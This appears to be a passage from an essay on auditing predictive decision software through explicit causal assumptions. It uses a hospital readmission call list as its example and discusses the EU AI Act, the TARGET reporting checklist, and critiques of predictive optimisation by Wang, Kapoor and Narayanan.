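The entries on the right could have turned out differently. The nurses might have said they phoned whoever looked worst, or the count of frail patients who weren't called might have been zero. If the file would look the same even if an assumption were false, the developer has stated the assumption without supporting it. High accuracy on held-out records doesn't support an assumption about the effect of calls either, because a model can predict those records equally well whether calls help or harm.

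The auditor should also find out who supplied each ground for the assumption and when. A nurse who made last year's calls knows more about them than the data team, and an explanation that someone wrote after seeing the results deserves less trust. It helps to ask the developer how the assumption could most plausibly be wrong, because a developer who can't think of an answer probably hasn't talked to the nurses.

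### What the law and reporting standards ask for

The EU AI Act will require part of this for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education and essential services. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers' data practices must cover "the formulation of assumptions", particularly about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who used healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need would have to put that assumption in writing. The article also calls for developers to check for harmful bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

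The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the technical documents a developer must keep. In them, the developer must describe the main design choices, including "the rationale and assumptions made", state what the system "is designed to optimise for", and explain why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI built into regulated products, which according to EY include medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The hospital would need legal advice on whether its software falls into either category.

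Medical researchers have had a more detailed standard, the TARGET statement, since September 2025. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, sets out its 21-item checklist for studies that use ordinary records to imitate a randomised trial. Researchers describe the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, the treatments, the follow-up, the outcomes and the causal contrast, and explain how they reproduced each part with their data. They also state the assumptions that identify each causal estimand and report how sensitive the results are to those assumptions.

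Writing out the imaginary trial can reveal mistakes that none of the four assumptions would bring to mind. TARGET requires researchers to make clear that follow-up starts when patients are assigned to a treatment. Suppose calls have no effect and 30 of 100 patients return, 6 of them before the nurses start phoning on the third day. The nurses then phone half of the remaining 94, and about 12 of those 47 return, or 26%. The uncalled group contains the other 47 and the 6 who had already returned, so 18 of its 53 patients return, or 34%, and the calls seem to lower readmission by 8 percentage points.

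None of these texts requires a developer to show that the quantity a system optimises equals the effect of its decisions on the operator's goal. Article 10 and Annex IV don't mention causal effects. TARGET does, but it is a guide to reporting studies and doesn't cover releasing software. A developer could also satisfy what all three say about assumptions by writing down a false one. A strict regulator might read "rationale" in Annex IV as requiring reasons for each assumption. Without waiting for that, a hospital can make a completed specification a condition of buying the software.

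### How much is at stake

Kern and colleagues consider a causal approach generally mandatory where decisions directly affect safety, health or legal outcomes, as in medical treatment or self-driving cars. For music recommendations and marketing offers, they think it is useful but often not strictly necessary, because mistakes do little harm, though Spotify uses causal methods for business reasons.

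They also think causal claims can do harm when the assumptions behind them are entirely speculative. In their example, a marketing system relies on the false assumption that it has accounted for customers' motivation and the season, so it attributes the whole increase in sales to a promotion. Without the causal language, the managers might have been less confident.

Some high-stakes decisions rest on speculative assumptions. A child welfare agency, for example, may have to decide which families to investigate while knowing little about why its staff made their past choices. Kern and colleagues say that in such cases unverifiable assumptions should be a red flag for deployment. This rule makes more sense as an instruction to stop and look for reasons to believe the assumptions, or to run a sensitivity analysis or a trial, than as a ban. A ban would stop nearly every high-stakes system that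 learns from past human decisions, because no records can verify unconfoundedness. Even a randomised trial relies on the unverified assumption that next year's patients will respond like this year's.

### If the alternative is a person's judgement

Refusing the software usually leaves the decision to a person, whose judgement also depends on unverified beliefs about what works. A nurse who phones one patient instead of another presumably thinks the call will help that patient more. If unverifiable assumptions count against the software, they arguably count against the nurse's decision too.

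It is reasonable to demand more evidence for the list than for the nurses' current practice, provided that somebody has measured how well current practice works. The hospital can read from its files that 229 of the 1,000 patients in group B returned last year, without assuming anything about confounding. To predict next year's returns under current practice, it has to assume only that next year will be similar. For the list, it also has to infer what would have happened to patients whom the nurses treated differently.

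But current practice may be bad. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes Kleinberg and colleagues' study of American bail decisions. In one simulation, using an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures depend on assumptions too, since nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. In another study he cites, 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using information it didn't have. Always returning the decision to unaided judges would lose whatever the algorithm could have added to the other judges' decisions.

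If the hospital's estimates are right, calling those 80 frail patients would prevent about 17 readmissions a year, and refusing the list would lose that benefit. Releasing the list without a trial would overrule nurses who may know things that aren't in the files. The trial changes treatment only for patients for whom the nurses' choices differ from the list, so the director should approve it and postpone the decision on wider use.

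### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that every predictive optimisation system should be presumed illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A hospital that phoned the patients with the highest predicted risk of readmission would be doing this. Wang and colleagues base their presumption on seven recurring flaws. They argue that these flaws undermine developers' claims that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient, and that technical fixes can't remove the flaws.

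"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight systems with serious consequences, chosen from 47 possible examples found in 387 reports, articles and web pages. They include COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, and the tool for predicting healthcare costs that Obermeyer's team audited. The paper finds some evidence of all seven flaws in every system, but rates the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, which it attributes mostly to company secrecy and a lack of research. The eight systems aren't a random sample, so the results can support a presumption against such systems but can't show that every one of them fails.

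A causal specification fully addresses only one of the flaws, the gap between prediction and intervention. A student may be very likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't keep her. A specification deals with this by making the effect of tutoring the estimand. Wang and colleagues reply that causal methods need more assumptions or more data, and that a lender might have to wait years to learn who repays. These requirements make causal methods slower and more expensive than a ready-made risk score, but they don't show that the methods fail.

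A specification can expose a mismatch between the target and the goal, but not fix it. For example, hiring software meant to find good tutors may actually predict their average rating from clients, which can reflect clients' prejudices. The person approving the system would see this in the entry for known gaps, but would still have to find a better measure or decide that the ratings are good enough.

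A specification can sometimes correct for differences between the training data and the place where the system is used. The Public Safety Assessment, another American court tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detain too many people. Reweighting the data can fix this if the places differ only in recorded features. Otherwise, the specification can only show that the local courts need their own evidence.

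Stating causal assumptions doesn't remove **the limits of prediction**. Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a model with two features did about as well as COMPAS with 137. How much these limits matter depends on the decision. Calling frail patients is worthwhile on average, even though 39% of those called return anyway and 40% would have stayed home without a call. A court, however, can't excuse jailing the wrong person on the grounds that its decisions are good on average.

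**Unequal errors between groups** can occur even when a score is equally well calibrated for each group. Suppose a score rates people's risk of reoffending as either 60% or 20%, and those ratings match the actual reoffending rates in two groups of 100 people. A court detains everyone rated 60%, which is 50 people in one group and 20 in the other. Among those who would not have reoffended, it detains 20 of 60 (33%) in the higher-risk group but only 8 of 72 (11%) in the lower-risk group. A specification can include these figures, but people have to decide whether they are acceptable.

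**The lack of a way to contest decisions** is a problem that a causal specification doesn't address. Wang and colleagues recount that, from 2013, an algorithm in the Netherlands wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, leaving some with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse. Even a correct estimate of the average effect of an investigation wouldn't have helped a parent whose file was wrong.

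The hospital could make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. A frail man recorded as robust gets no call and probably never learns that a list existed. He needs an explanation he can understand, a way to correct his file and someone with the authority to change the decision. Wang and colleagues point out that explanations and appeals take staff time, which reduces the savings developers promise, so the director should ask for the cost of appeals before she accepts any estimate of savings.

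Finally, people may **game the system**. Officials once considered allocating kidneys partly by how long each patient would live after a transplant. People would have been more likely to receive a kidney if their own failed at a younger age, so they would have had less reason to look after their kidneys. This was one reason for rejecting the plan. A specification can include the assumption that people won't change their behaviour in response to the policy, and its conditions for withdrawal can cover what to do if they change it, but neither removes the incentive.

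The justification a system needs depends on more than the stakes. Wang and colleagues require more justification from governments than from most private firms, and more when people can't avoid the decision-maker or when the system imposes burdens instead of offering opportunities. By these criteria, a system that decides who gets a phone call from a nurse needs much less justification than one that decides who is detained before trial.

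Whether a system should be used also depends on the alternatives. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives such as simple published categories, or partial lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They concede that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause other serious harm. A developer should therefore have to show that the system does better than a simple rule as well as unaided judgement.

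### Can an institution state its goals in advance?

Narayanan, a co-author of that paper, has since made a broader argument that casts doubt on the idea of a specification. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in his 1959 essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"* that administrators discover what they value by comparing particular policies and choosing between them, rather than by agreeing on their values first and then looking for the best policy. Someone might know which of two bail rules she prefers without being able to say how much safety she would give up for more liberty.

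An algorithm needs its goals in advance. Narayanan warns that when officials can't supply them, the most persistent party may get its way, or engineers may pick whatever is easiest to compute. He thinks this has happened in organ transplants, where algorithms have favoured total benefit over other moral considerations without much public debate.

He also argues that staff need discretion because no policy can foresee every case. Judges who override risk scores, for example, often do so because they consider young defendants less to blame, a factor the designers had left out. An analysis of the score alone would miss much of what determines how people are treated. He therefore wants researchers to study the whole organisation, including its appeals, staff and the people it makes decisions about.

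The best reply starts from Narayanan's own proposals. He wants goals to be explicit and understandable to the public, and he accepts that officials may have to work them out while building and testing models. A causal specification can be a draft in that process. The hospital's board may not know how to weigh sick patients against those who benefit most, but it can choose between preventing 120 readmissions in group B and preventing 30 in the sicker group C. If it chooses C, the next draft can include the weight this choice implies. This is close to Lindblom's method, but with the consequences of each policy estimated in advance.

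Narayanan also supports causal research on interventions and cost–benefit analysis that accounts for who gains and who loses. He describes a survey by Stevenson and Mayson in which people chose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Their answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk score can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. A court that had specified the harm of detention might have decided not to use a score.

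Comparing policies can also lead an institution to question its budget. Calling the 600 robust patients as well as the 400 frail ones would prevent another 36 readmissions a year but would take 600 more calls. A data team told only to rank patients would have no reason to present that option to the board.

This reply leaves open who should make the choice. If engineers set the weight on group C, a clear specification makes that easy to see, but it doesn't give them the authority to do it. In a public hospital, that authority has to come from people who answer to the patients and the public.
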